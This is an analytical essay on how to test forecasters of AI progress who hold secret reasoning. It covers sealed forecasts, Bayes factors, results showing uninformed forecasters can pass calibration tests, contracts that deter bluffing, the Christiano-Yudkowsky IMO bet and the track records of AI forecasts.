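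2. Before a deadline, each participant publishes a single salted commitment to all its probabilities for the round.
3. After the deadline, the contract stores the market prices from that moment as the baseline.
4. Each participant opens its commitment, and the contract verifies it.
5. Once the time for revealing is over, the contract reads the outcomes and calculates the scores.

Sealing the forecasts stops participants from copying one another. Participants must reveal their forecasts before the contract reads the outcomes, so they have little chance to see how a forecast turned out before deciding whether to reveal it. They also can't choose questions that flatter them. But Nechepurenko and Shuvalov overstate this when they write that nobody can selectively report such a record. Anyone with a blockchain address can take part, so one forecaster could use many addresses as pseudonyms and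 report only the best record.

A participant's score is the market's average Brier score minus its own. Copying the market therefore earns exactly zero, and a positive score means beating it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many resolved questions, n, it takes to detect a true advantage of size α:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/α)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

The market price is b, the participant's probability is p and the true probability is q. The 1.645 means that a participant with no advantage would pass the test only 5% of the time, and the 0.842 means that one with the full advantage would pass 80% of the time. If events happen half the time and participants typically differ from the market by 15 percentage points, it takes about 350 questions to show an advantage of 0.02 and about 1,400 to show an advantage of 0.01. A forecaster who got twenty answers a year would need more than seventeen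 years to show an advantage of 0.02.

This is so much more than Alice's 56 partly because the test is stricter. Alice only had to show that her 70% fitted the events better than Bob's 50%. To show an advantage in Brier score over a market forecast of 50%, she has to rule out the possibility that the two would score equally well on average, as they would if the events happened 60% of the time.

A participant whose probabilities are correct needs fewer questions to demonstrate skill when those probabilities are further from the market's. The advantage on each question averages the square of the gap, (b − p)², while the noise grows only in proportion to the gap. For events that happen about half the time, a participant who is correctly 10 points away from the market needs about 620 questions, compared with about 155 at 20 points and about 70 at 30 points. In one passage, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov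 instead attribute this effect to a standard error that shrinks as the gap widens, but their own formula implies that the standard error grows.

The paper also has a leaderboard of well-known AI models, but its scores are simulated. The model names are placeholders, and the scores don't measure how well the real models forecast. Confusingly, according to the introduction, all the numbers come from the live system. The sample-size calculation doesn't depend on the simulation, but it assumes that the questions are independent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge that several markets on one election, for example, would break that assumption.

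### Few questions about AI, and most of them related

Forecasts about AI capabilities are rarely independent of one another. Suppose Alice seals forecasts of ten milestones, all of which will happen if AI progress is fast and none of which will happen if it is slow. She thinks fast progress is 70% likely, and Bob thinks it is 50% likely. All ten happen. Treating the milestones as independent gives a Bayes factor of 1.4¹⁰, or about 29. The correct figure is 1.4, because Alice and Bob disagreed only about how likely fast progress was.

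Real milestones are less tightly linked, but even a moderate correlation greatly reduces the evidence that a set of questions provides. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of 0.3, fifty questions provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that to four.

Dawid and Musio set out a proper way to add up scores on related questions, in which each probability takes account of the outcomes so far. After the first of the ten milestones happens, Alice and Bob would both raise their probabilities for the other nine to nearly 100%, and from then on neither would gain on the other. This method requires forecasters to update as results arrive. Someone who seals every forecast at once should also record how the questions are related, for instance by sealing one set of probabilities for fast progress and another for slow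 progress, along with the chance of each.

The forecast people care about most may also be the last to resolve. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and another gives it 5%. If AGI arrives by then, the result favors the first forecaster by a Bayes factor of 12, but forecasts of its arrival are no longer needed. If it doesn't, the result favors the second by a factor of only 2.4. Either way, the evidence comes too late for anyone making a decision in 2027.

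A bet on AI progress shows how slowly evidence of skill builds up. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain a Bayes factor of 2, or "1 bit of epistemic credit". If none did, Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit. They had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would make a bold prediction too, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

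Yudkowsky won the bet. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question about it on the play-money market Manifold, resolved to yes in December 2025 with Christiano's agreement. After four years, two of the best-known thinkers on AI risk had produced evidence amounting to a single factor of 2. It would take seven such wins in a row to pass 100. Even the factor of 2 may be too high, since Christiano had warned that neither of them had thought very carefully about the Olympiad and that he was mostly testing a hunch about a field he had never worked in.

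The market did better than either of them. Shortly after the bet appeared, one trader pushed the market's price down from 58% to 40%. Anyone who had stuck with 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.5 and Christiano by a factor of 5. As in Kavaler and Smorodinsky's rain example, the winner of a two-person comparison can still be well behind somebody outside it. One market price on one question doesn't prove that the crowd was wiser, though. The same trader complained that a long bet would tie up his money for years, which gives traders a reason to leave wrong prices uncorrected, so a market on a distant AI milestone can be a poor baseline.

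The date of a forecast matters as much as the number. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals of July 2025 mostly reflected abilities that earlier results had already shown. One model released before the contest could solve a medium-difficulty problem when given several attempts. A forecaster who predicted gold in June 2025 was drawing on results already published, while someone who had sealed a forecast of 60% in February 2022 would have been well ahead of both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Scorers should therefore compare each forecast with what others were saying on the day its author sealed it.

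### Questions on which the secret makes a difference

If two views give an event the same probability, the Bayes factor is 1 whether or not the event happens. A forecaster with hidden reasoning therefore needs short-term questions on which that reasoning gives a different probability from rival views. When the hidden reasoning gives a correct probability of 70% and the rival view gives 20%, the average gain is 0.58 per question, and a Bayes factor of 100 takes about eight independent questions instead of the 56 or 229 needed with ordinary questions.

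Questions on which rival camps' forecasts differ can be hard to find. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brought together people who expect superintelligence within about a decade and people who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. The two groups found that they agreed about a lot, including that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI. If that is right, both camps could score equally well for years and still disagree about what comes next.

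Hidden reasoning may be easier to test with short-term questions than a general worldview, because it is often more specific. Suppose Jane Doe believes that two particular training methods combine well. If she is right, there should be signs long before anyone uses the combination to design a chip, such as unusually fast progress on small engineering tasks. She should seal an explanation of how each short-term question follows from her argument. Otherwise she could do well on the questions for unrelated reasons and credit the hidden argument afterwards. The Olympiad bet had this problem. When it resolved, one commenter admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

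### When the questions give the reasoning away

A well-chosen list of questions can lead readers to the secret reasoning. If Jane Doe publishes forecasts about progress on one obscure training method, and then about another, a competent rival will soon think of combining the two methods. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. Sealing the probabilities doesn't prevent it, because people can still read the questions.

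Suppose a rival laboratory could think of 1,000 pairs of methods worth trying, all equally promising. If only five of those pairs would lead anyone to ask Jane Doe's question, publishing the question would cut the rival's search by a factor of 200. If 400 of them would, the factor would be only 2.5.

A listener can learn a lot from a forecast on a question that reveals little to a rival. The listener learns more when the outcome would be surprising on ordinary views, while the rival learns more when few secrets could have led someone to ask the question. For example, "Will the best public model's score on a test of circuit layout double by the end of 2027?" could have a quite surprising answer, yet hundreds of different secrets could have prompted it. Very few could have prompted a question that names a training method. Jane Doe should therefore ask about results rather than methods. The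 drawback is that success then supports every argument that predicted the same result, including ones she never thought of. That may not matter much to a listener who wants to know whether to take her forecast seriously, but it should matter to one who wants to know whether her particular argument is sound.

She could also let other people choose the questions, as Foresight Arena does. If an outside organisation publishes 200 questions about AI and everyone answers all of them, the list reveals nothing about her. She can copy the market price on the 192 questions where her secret makes no difference, and give her own probabilities on the other eight. She loses almost no evidence this way, because a forecast that matches the baseline adds neither advantage nor noise. But an outside list may not contain eight questions that suit her. She could suggest some through the organisation, without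 her name attached, but an odd question will still stand out.

Opening the forecasts also reveals which eight questions she treated differently. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a future version of their system might score only the markets where a participant clearly disagrees with the price. That may be a sensible way to study forecasting programs, but it would show everyone which questions a forecaster's dangerous secret bears on. If revealing that pattern would still be harmful after the questions resolve, a trusted reviewer could check the sealed probabilities privately and publish only the total score.

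Sealing the questions would stop both leaks, but then nobody else could answer them. A Bayes factor requires another forecaster's probabilities, and asking people afterwards what they would have said is a poor substitute because they already know what happened. Jane Doe could seal a base rate for each question, but then she would be choosing the forecast that hers is compared with. She will usually earn more trust with a somewhat less revealing question that others can answer in advance than with a perfect one that only she has seen.

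## How an uninformed forecaster can pass a test, and how stakes deter bluffing

### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can give calibrated rain forecasts, whatever the weather does. The forecaster does this by choosing some of the forecasts at random.

Randomness matters because an opponent who controlled the weather could beat any predictable forecaster. The opponent would make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. It would always rain after a forecast of 30%, for example, and every forecast would miss by at least 50 percentage points.

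Foster later published a simpler method that shows how a coin toss helps. The forecaster uses only whole percentages and needs no information about the weather except a record of how often it rained after each one. If a percentage has matched how often it rained after that forecast, the forecaster uses it again. Otherwise, 0% can only have been too low and 100% can only have been too high, so somewhere between them a percentage that has been too low must sit next to one that has been too high, say 42% and 43%. The forecaster picks between these two with a weighted coin that favours the one with the smaller total error. Rain makes the record worse if the forecast was 42% and better if it was 43%, and a dry day does the reverse. Because the two numbers are almost equal, these effects nearly cancel on average, and the errors shrink relative to the number of forecasts.

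This takes a lot of questions, and the forecaster has to learn the answer to each before making the next forecast, so nobody could do it with twenty AI milestones a year. But since it can be done with enough questions, even a very long calibrated record doesn't prove that the forecaster knows anything.

### Why a cleverer test doesn't help

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem goes far beyond calibration. Take any test that uses a fixed number of questions, looks only at the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, and usually passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass it about as reliably. The argument treats the test as a game:

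1. The forecaster chooses a theory, meaning a rule that gives the probability of the next outcome after any possible history. Nature chooses the process that really produces the outcomes. The forecaster wants to pass and nature wants the forecaster to fail, so one side's gain is the other's loss.
2. Suppose nature had to reveal its process first. The forecaster would simply state nature's own probabilities, and would pass at least 95% of the time if that is how often the test passes a truthful forecaster.
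3. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, it makes no difference who moves first in such a game, provided both sides may randomise.
4. The forecaster can therefore do practically as well without knowing nature's process. Some random way of choosing theories will pass almost 95% of the time, whatever happens.

Step 2 assumes that the tester has ruled out no theory in advance, so the test must be fair to a truthful forecaster whatever the truth is. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, identify this as one of two key assumptions. The other is that the tester has a finite amount of data. Dropping only one of them may not stop a bluffer. Even if everyone agrees that the order of the outcomes carries no information, a bluffer can still pass any finite test, and unlimited data doesn't help a tester who has ruled nothing out. Sandroni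 and Shmaya built a test that works when both assumptions are dropped, but it requires unlimited data, which no real tester has.

The proof shows that a winning strategy exists without showing how to find it. Lance Fortnow and Vohra have designed a test that takes a great deal of computation to cheat. Few people will try to fool the public this way, but passing a test designed for a lone forecaster may mean very little.

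### Ruling theories out, or bringing in a rival

A tester who can rule out enough theories in advance can catch a bluffer. Suppose everyone agrees that AI progress will be either fast, giving each of ten independent milestones a 90% chance, or slow, giving each a 10% chance. The forecaster must declare which. "Fast" passes if at least six milestones happen, and "slow" passes if at most four do. A forecaster who knows which is true passes 99.8% of the time, while one who tosses a coin passes about half the time.

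The test stops working if the forecaster may also declare "an even chance of fast or slow". That theory could be true, so a fair test would have to accept it whether nine milestones happened or one, and every bluffer would choose it. Ruling theories out therefore helps only if the tester also rules out mixtures of the remaining ones. That is difficult in a dispute about AI, where people disagree about which theories are reasonable and a secret argument may support one that nobody else has considered.

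Comparing rivals doesn't require such a list. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes a result by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein about two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. Either the Bayes factor will identify that forecaster, or the other one's forecasts were close to the truth. This is more reassuring for someone who only wants good forecasts than for someone trying to find out whether a secret argument is sound. The result also assumes that one of the two is informed, and Sandroni and Wojciech Olszewski have shown that two ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test.

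### Could a forecaster seal a complete theory?

*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test that requires neither a rival forecaster nor a restricted list of theories. The forecaster must submit a complete theory before any data arrive, including what it would predict after events that never happen.

The tester starts with an endless list of sample sequences, such as all those that eventually settle into "no" for ever. For each one, the tester uses the theory to find a point so late that reality is very unlikely to follow the sequence that far and then depart from it. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 1/2^(k+1) for the first sequence, 1/2^(k+2) for the second, and so on, so the chance that reality does this for any of them is at most

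1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + … = 1/2^k

The theory fails only if this happens for every value of k, so the true theory has no chance of failing. But however a bluffer randomises, there are sequences of events on which the bluffer is certain to fail.

Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that a bluffer is likely to meet such a sequence, and they don't recommend the test. If the tester considers only finitely many possible processes, a bluffer can still be nearly certain of passing under each of them.

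A forecaster might be able to submit a complete theory without publishing it by sealing it, though this is an inference from their work, which doesn't discuss the idea. For ten yes-or-no questions that resolve in a known order, a complete theory consists of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 probabilities. Twenty questions need about a million, which still fits in a small file, and for longer lists the forecaster could seal a program instead. The commitment would fix every probability before the first outcome, as the test requires.

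If Jane Doe committed to her theory with a hash tree, she could later reveal only the probabilities for the history that actually happened. But the tester would then be judging stated forecasts against outcomes, and Sandroni showed that a bluffer can pass that kind of test. Revealing the whole theory avoids this problem but may give away her hidden reasoning, because a table showing which milestones make others more likely is a fair summary of an argument about AI. To keep the reasoning hidden, a trusted reviewer would have to run the test privately.

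A complete theory also can't account for news outside its list of questions. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, cite evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that people who revised their forecasts more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time. A test that fixes everything at the start wouldn't measure this skill. Such a test may be acceptable for a forecast that rests on one secret argument, but it would be a poor way to judge a forecaster in general.

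### Cheaper ways to look skilled

Most bluffers won't need the minimax theorem, because much simpler tricks work.

One way an uninformed forecaster can pass a test is to answer easy questions. When AI systems are breaking records on a test every few months, the answer to "Will a model beat the current record by next December?" is almost certainly yes. A forecaster who gives 99% to events that really have a 99% chance will average a Brier score of about 0.01, while one who correctly gives 70% to harder events will average 0.21, which looks far worse. Foresight Arena prevents forecasters from gaining this advantage by giving everyone the same questions.

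Forecasters can also exaggerate. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty if forecasters care about their average score, but in a contest with one prize they care about coming first. Suppose 100 people forecast ten independent events, and all know that each event has a 70% chance of happening. If everyone says 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the draw for the prize. Someone who instead says 100% every time will beat the other 99 if at least nine of the events happen, which has a 15% chance, and will otherwise come last. Exaggerating makes this person fifteen times as likely to win, even though it worsens their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

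Fame rewards overconfidence much as a contest with one prize does, because people remember whoever predicted a breakthrough with total confidence and forget those who were just as confident and wrong. Jens Witkowski and colleagues have proposed a remedy for formal contests, though it can't be applied to public opinion. For each event, the organisers hold a lottery for one point, with better odds for contestants whose forecasts score better, and whoever has the most points at the end wins. If the events are independent, contestants then do best by reporting what they actually believe.

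Forecasters who fear looking foolish more than they want to win tend to copy the consensus. A bluffer can also copy it to hide ignorance. Jane Doe could hide her secret by copying the market on 192 of 200 questions, but a bluffer could copy the same 192 and guess the other eight. Their full records would look almost equally good, so readers should judge only the eight forecasts that differ from the market.

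Finally, a forecaster who can influence the outcome can pass the test without knowing anything. A manager at an AI company can predict a March launch and then schedule it, or predict a test score and have staff train the model for that test until it reaches the score. This is a particular problem when the reasoning is hidden, because the laboratory staff most likely to have real secrets also have the most control over events. A famous outsider has some influence too, since a public forecast that a method will succeed may attract the money and people that make it succeed. Sealing the forecast prevents that, but the manager can still bring about the predicted outcome. Readers should give little credit for correct forecasts on questions that the forecaster's employer can settle.

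### Contracts that a bluffer would turn down

Stakes are supposed to make bluffing expensive. Besides testing forecasters, one can ask whether they will agree to pay if they fail.

A penalty for failing doesn't help if bluffers can pass the test. Suppose a funder pays $10,000 for a theory and charges $50,000 if it fails a test that the true theory fails 5% of the time. An informed forecaster expects to earn $10,000 − 0.05 × $50,000 = $7,500. A bluffer who can manipulate the test expects almost the same, so any penalty large enough to deter the bluffer will deter the informed forecaster too. With Olszewski and Sandroni's own test, the bluffer can't rule out being certain to fail, which would mean a net loss of $50,000 − $10,000 = $40,000. But that deters only people who judge a contract by its worst case, and many bluffers are more optimistic.

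Whitmeyer and Zhang analyse a contract that relies on the forecaster's ability to find things out. Suppose a project has either a 75% or a 25% chance of success, and a private experiment indicates the correct figure three times out of four. Suppose also, using invented sums, that the experiment costs $5,000 and the funder pays the forecaster $45,000. The forecaster then names the outcome they think is less likely, and pays $100,000 if it happens.

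A bluffer with no idea which figure is right names the wrong outcome half the time and loses $5,000 on average. An expert who runs the experiment after signing names the wrong outcome three times in eight and expects to earn

$45,000 − 3/8 × $100,000 − $5,000 = $2,500

The expert is willing to sign because the experiment reduces the risk, and a bluffer can't run it. If experts couldn't learn anything new either, every bluffer would also accept any contract that experts would accept regardless of their beliefs.

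Even so, Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that all experts accept can deter every bluffer. Stakes deter people who know they are guessing, but not people who believe their own unfounded forecasts. In the example, someone convinced for terrible reasons that the project has only a 25% chance of success will name success as the outcome that won't happen. They will sign the contract because they expect to earn $20,000.

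This limits how much trust a stake can earn. In the first section's example, nine of the 36 people who claimed that AGI was near (25%) had sound reasons. Suppose a stake deters every conscious bluffer and nobody else. If a third of the other 27 are bluffing, the listener's confidence that a remaining claimant has sound reasons rises to 9/(9 + 18) = 33%. If two-thirds are, it rises to 50%. Nobody knows the real share, but sincere error seems common enough among people who worry about AI that the lower figure may be closer to the truth.

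A funder can also make forecasters compete. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each one a small fee, plus or minus an amount that depends on how much better or worse their Brier score is than a rival's. Suppose the fee is $2,000 and the adjustment is $100,000 times the difference between the two scores. A forecaster who knows the true probability expects at least the fee, whatever the rival forecasts. One who knows only that it lies between 20% and 60% can say 40%, but that could be 20 points off. If it is, and the rival knows the true probability, the expected deduction is $100,000 × 0.2² = $4,000, twice the fee.

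This works with a single event, which helps because AI questions resolve so slowly. But it, too, deters only bluffers who fear the worst case, and two bluffers who agree to give identical forecasts can collect their fees without risk.

### Christiano's challenge to Yudkowsky

A bet is the simplest contract of this sort, and it needs no funder. In 2021 Christiano tried to use bets to settle a long argument with Yudkowsky about whether AI would transform the world gradually or all at once. Yudkowsky thought that breakthroughs such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, should have surprised people with Christiano's views. Christiano disagreed, and offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology.

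Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano mostly agreed about the near future. He expected business as usual until the world suddenly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth all the way, but both would predict the next few years by extending the same trends. He suggested that Christiano write down what he expected over the next five years so that Yudkowsky could look for something to dispute. Christiano answered that if they did agree about those years, Yudkowsky shouldn't cite them afterwards as evidence for his side.

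Christiano was right about that, since predictions that both sides share can't favour either of them.

He also said he wanted numbers because, without them, neither side could say what a run of surprises or non-surprises proved. If Yudkowsky gave 20% to each of five surprising events, Christiano gave 5%, and none of them happened, the Bayes factor in Christiano's favor would be (0.95/0.80)⁵ = 2.4, assuming the events were independent.

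After discussing romantic chatbots, machine translation and self-driving cars, Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they disagreed about the Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting the challenge by 2025, and Yudkowsky said his own figure was at least twice that. Christiano started below 4% and moved to 8% for a gold medal after looking up old problems and medal thresholds.

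Christiano and Yudkowsky staked their credibility instead of money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also wrote down how losing would change his other beliefs. His probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. More forecasters should do this, because it ties a small question to the large one people care about and lets readers check later whether the loser changed their mind.

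In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold (the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the thread on his blog). The AI systems solved five of the six problems but not the last, which Epoch AI judged much harder. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky had not given a probability for it, so Christiano gained nothing from being right.

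The terms still left some room for argument. Early in the conversation, both men had talked about what would be possible "by the end of 2025", but the later terms required an AI built before the contest, as Christiano pointed out in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged success, and Christiano conceded. A loser's concession is very good evidence because the loser has an incentive to look for a loophole.

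Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records a contract on another market with a similar title and about $1 million in trades. That contract depended on whether either of two prize competitions showed that an AI had won. Trades listed there put "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so anyone who bet "Yes" after reading only the title could have been right about AI and still lost their money.

### When the stake is too small, or nobody can collect

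People usually bet on AI for small sums. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, azsantosk (2023) describes a wager with Michael Vassar for which they named an adjudicator in advance. Vassar asked by email how winning such a bet could make people "actually" update their beliefs.

A small bet costs a bluffer very little. Suppose somebody believes an event has an 8% chance but says 16% to get attention, and finds an opponent who will bet at 12%. For every $100 in the pot, the bluffer puts up $12 and the opponent $88, so the bluffer expects to lose

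0.92 × $12 − 0.08 × $88 = $4

Even a $10,000 pot costs the bluffer only $400 on average, which is cheap publicity for someone who sells AI advice. The stake has to be large compared with what the bluffer gains from being believed, as with the deposits on sealed forecasts.

Bets on catastrophe have a worse problem, because the winner may not live to collect. When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a bet on rapid economic growth, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky could win once the world seemed likely to end before four years of growth could take place. Christiano admitted in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that paying out only just before the end was "kind of unsatisfying".

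The usual solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Paying first makes the bet possible, but the bet then closely resembles a loan at about 5.5% annual interest above inflation. Someone who needed cash might accept those terms without believing in doom, and the lender has to trust the pessimist to set aside money for repayment despite expecting the world to end.

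### Rich traders and well-informed ones

The trader who opened the Manifold market on the Olympiad suggested using play-money wealth as a measure of knowledge, since winning many bets makes a person richer. If Christiano and Yudkowsky each began with 1,000 units and Christiano risked 333 against Yudkowsky's 37, a gold medal would leave Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one, which is the same as the Bayes factor.

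The match depends on both men starting with the same amount and choosing stakes that fit their beliefs. With real money, people start with very different amounts. Losing $10,000 is a serious sacrifice for a student and trivial for an investor, so the size of a bet matters less than how much losing it would hurt.

A bet on the 2024 US presidential election shows how hard a large stake is to interpret. A French trader who called himself Théo bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump at Polymarket, through several accounts. At the time, outsiders couldn't tell whether he was trying to push up the price, was reckless, or knew something. After winning, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had paid for private polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote, so he did have hidden reasoning. But someone certain of Trump's victory had given it only twice the probability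 that someone who said 50% had, however much money they bet. The size of Théo's stake was evidence that he was sincere, but the result added only a little evidence that his polls were good.

### When the insiders really do know

In other cases, the bettors may have been right because they had seen confidential information. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with fraud and money laundering. According to Fortune (2026), they allege he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on the most-searched people of 2025 after seeing Google's unpublished list. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

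That case concerned search trends, but traders have also bet on AI companies' plans. OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* relays an analysis that flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes one instance in which 13 brand-new accounts bet more than $309,000 shortly before the company launched its web browser. These patterns don't prove that any particular trader was an insider.

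Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi courted traders with inside information, arguing that their bets were a useful "signal". A market price can indeed show what insiders believe without revealing their reasons. But an employee who has promised to keep a secret may lose their job or face prosecution for betting on it, so the people with the best private evidence about AI often can't use a stake to earn trust. Betting anonymously from a new account doesn't earn them trust either, because nobody knows whose judgement the winnings reflect.

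A forecaster who is free to bet may still reveal too much by betting. If thirteen new accounts all backed a specific and dangerous capability, rival laboratories would notice and look for the reason. A forecaster whose reasoning must stay secret would do better to bet privately with one discreet opponent, seal the terms, and publish them after the event. The opponent would still learn which capability the bet was about, so the choice of opponent matters as much as the odds.

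## How the public records of AI forecasters have held up

Superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, underestimated AI progress more than AI researchers did when both groups forecast it. Their scored records came mostly from political and economic questions that resolved fairly soon. No AI researcher had a comparable record in 2022, so someone who trusted only forecasters with scored records would have asked the superforecasters about AI.

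### Four AI questions in a tournament about catastrophe

The evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy.

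The organisers could not wait until 2050 or 2100 to score the questions about those years, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another skilled group will answer. This method would work badly for judging hidden reasoning, because someone with a sound argument that nobody else has heard would score best by ignoring it.

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned well-known tests of AI, and these are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

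| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer on all four questions. Multiplying the ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the questions were independent. All four depended largely on how fast language models improved, and if they amount to one question, the factor is more like 2 to 4.

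Across all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and here the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. So the AI experts may have understood something the superforecasters missed, or experts may tend to expect a lot of progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

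The typical participant in either group also failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or continuing the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but even that didn't clearly beat continuing the trend.

Forecasters were already known to underestimate AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best MATH score a year ahead. They expected 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. Steinhardt published this result in July 2022, while the tournament was still running, but its participants still underestimated progress on MATH.

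### People who already expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed a very different group, asking them to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year, and 421 people replied. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

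Ten of the survey's eleven questions could be scored. The other asked about a risk category that OpenAI abolished. On five benchmarks, the median forecasts were mostly good. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems (forecast 40%, actual 40.7%), and about RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. They were 7 points too high on a programming test and 13 too low on simple computer tasks. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test made from hacking competitions, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%.

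The forecasters did worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a median forecast of $16 billion against an actual figure of $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

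Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated its sales by half. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest. People with longer timelines were slightly more accurate overall, though the gap could easily have been luck. Epoch AI points out that someone can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to whether AI can do real work. The survey therefore gives no good reason to trust one group's forecasts over the other's.

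*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and by less than one might think. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to eighteen.

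That correction would have been very useful in early 2025, but Todd worked it out afterwards. Company leaders also raise money by promising fast progress, so they would probably have made similar predictions even if progress had been slow. Still, the people with the most access to unpublished evidence did better than those with the best records of scored forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also announced a panel that will repeatedly question experts about AI progress. The panel could eventually separate skill from a general tendency to expect fast progress, if it includes enough questions on which the optimists turn out to be wrong.

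### Grading a story

Kokotajlo's reputation owes a lot to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that told the story of the next five years, year by year. Anyone can check some of its claims, such as what the largest models would cost to train. Its descriptions of the public mood and the amount of hype are hard to grade in a way that would satisfy a sceptic. A grader would first have to decide which sentences were predictions. There is also a selection problem, because people remember this story for how well it did and have forgotten most of the others from 2021.

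*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was a fairer test, since Kokotajlo was already well known and many people read the scenario before any of it could come true. It was meant to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", and described AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, published the most detailed grades in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They calculated a pace for each numerical prediction. If a score was predicted to rise by 20 points in a period and it rose by 13, the pace would be 65%. They concluded that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in the original grading, but they thought this was a worse measure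 and led with the less flattering 65%.

They also judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. That is harder to interpret, because there is no way to calculate whether politics or company strategy is moving at 65% or 100% of the predicted pace.

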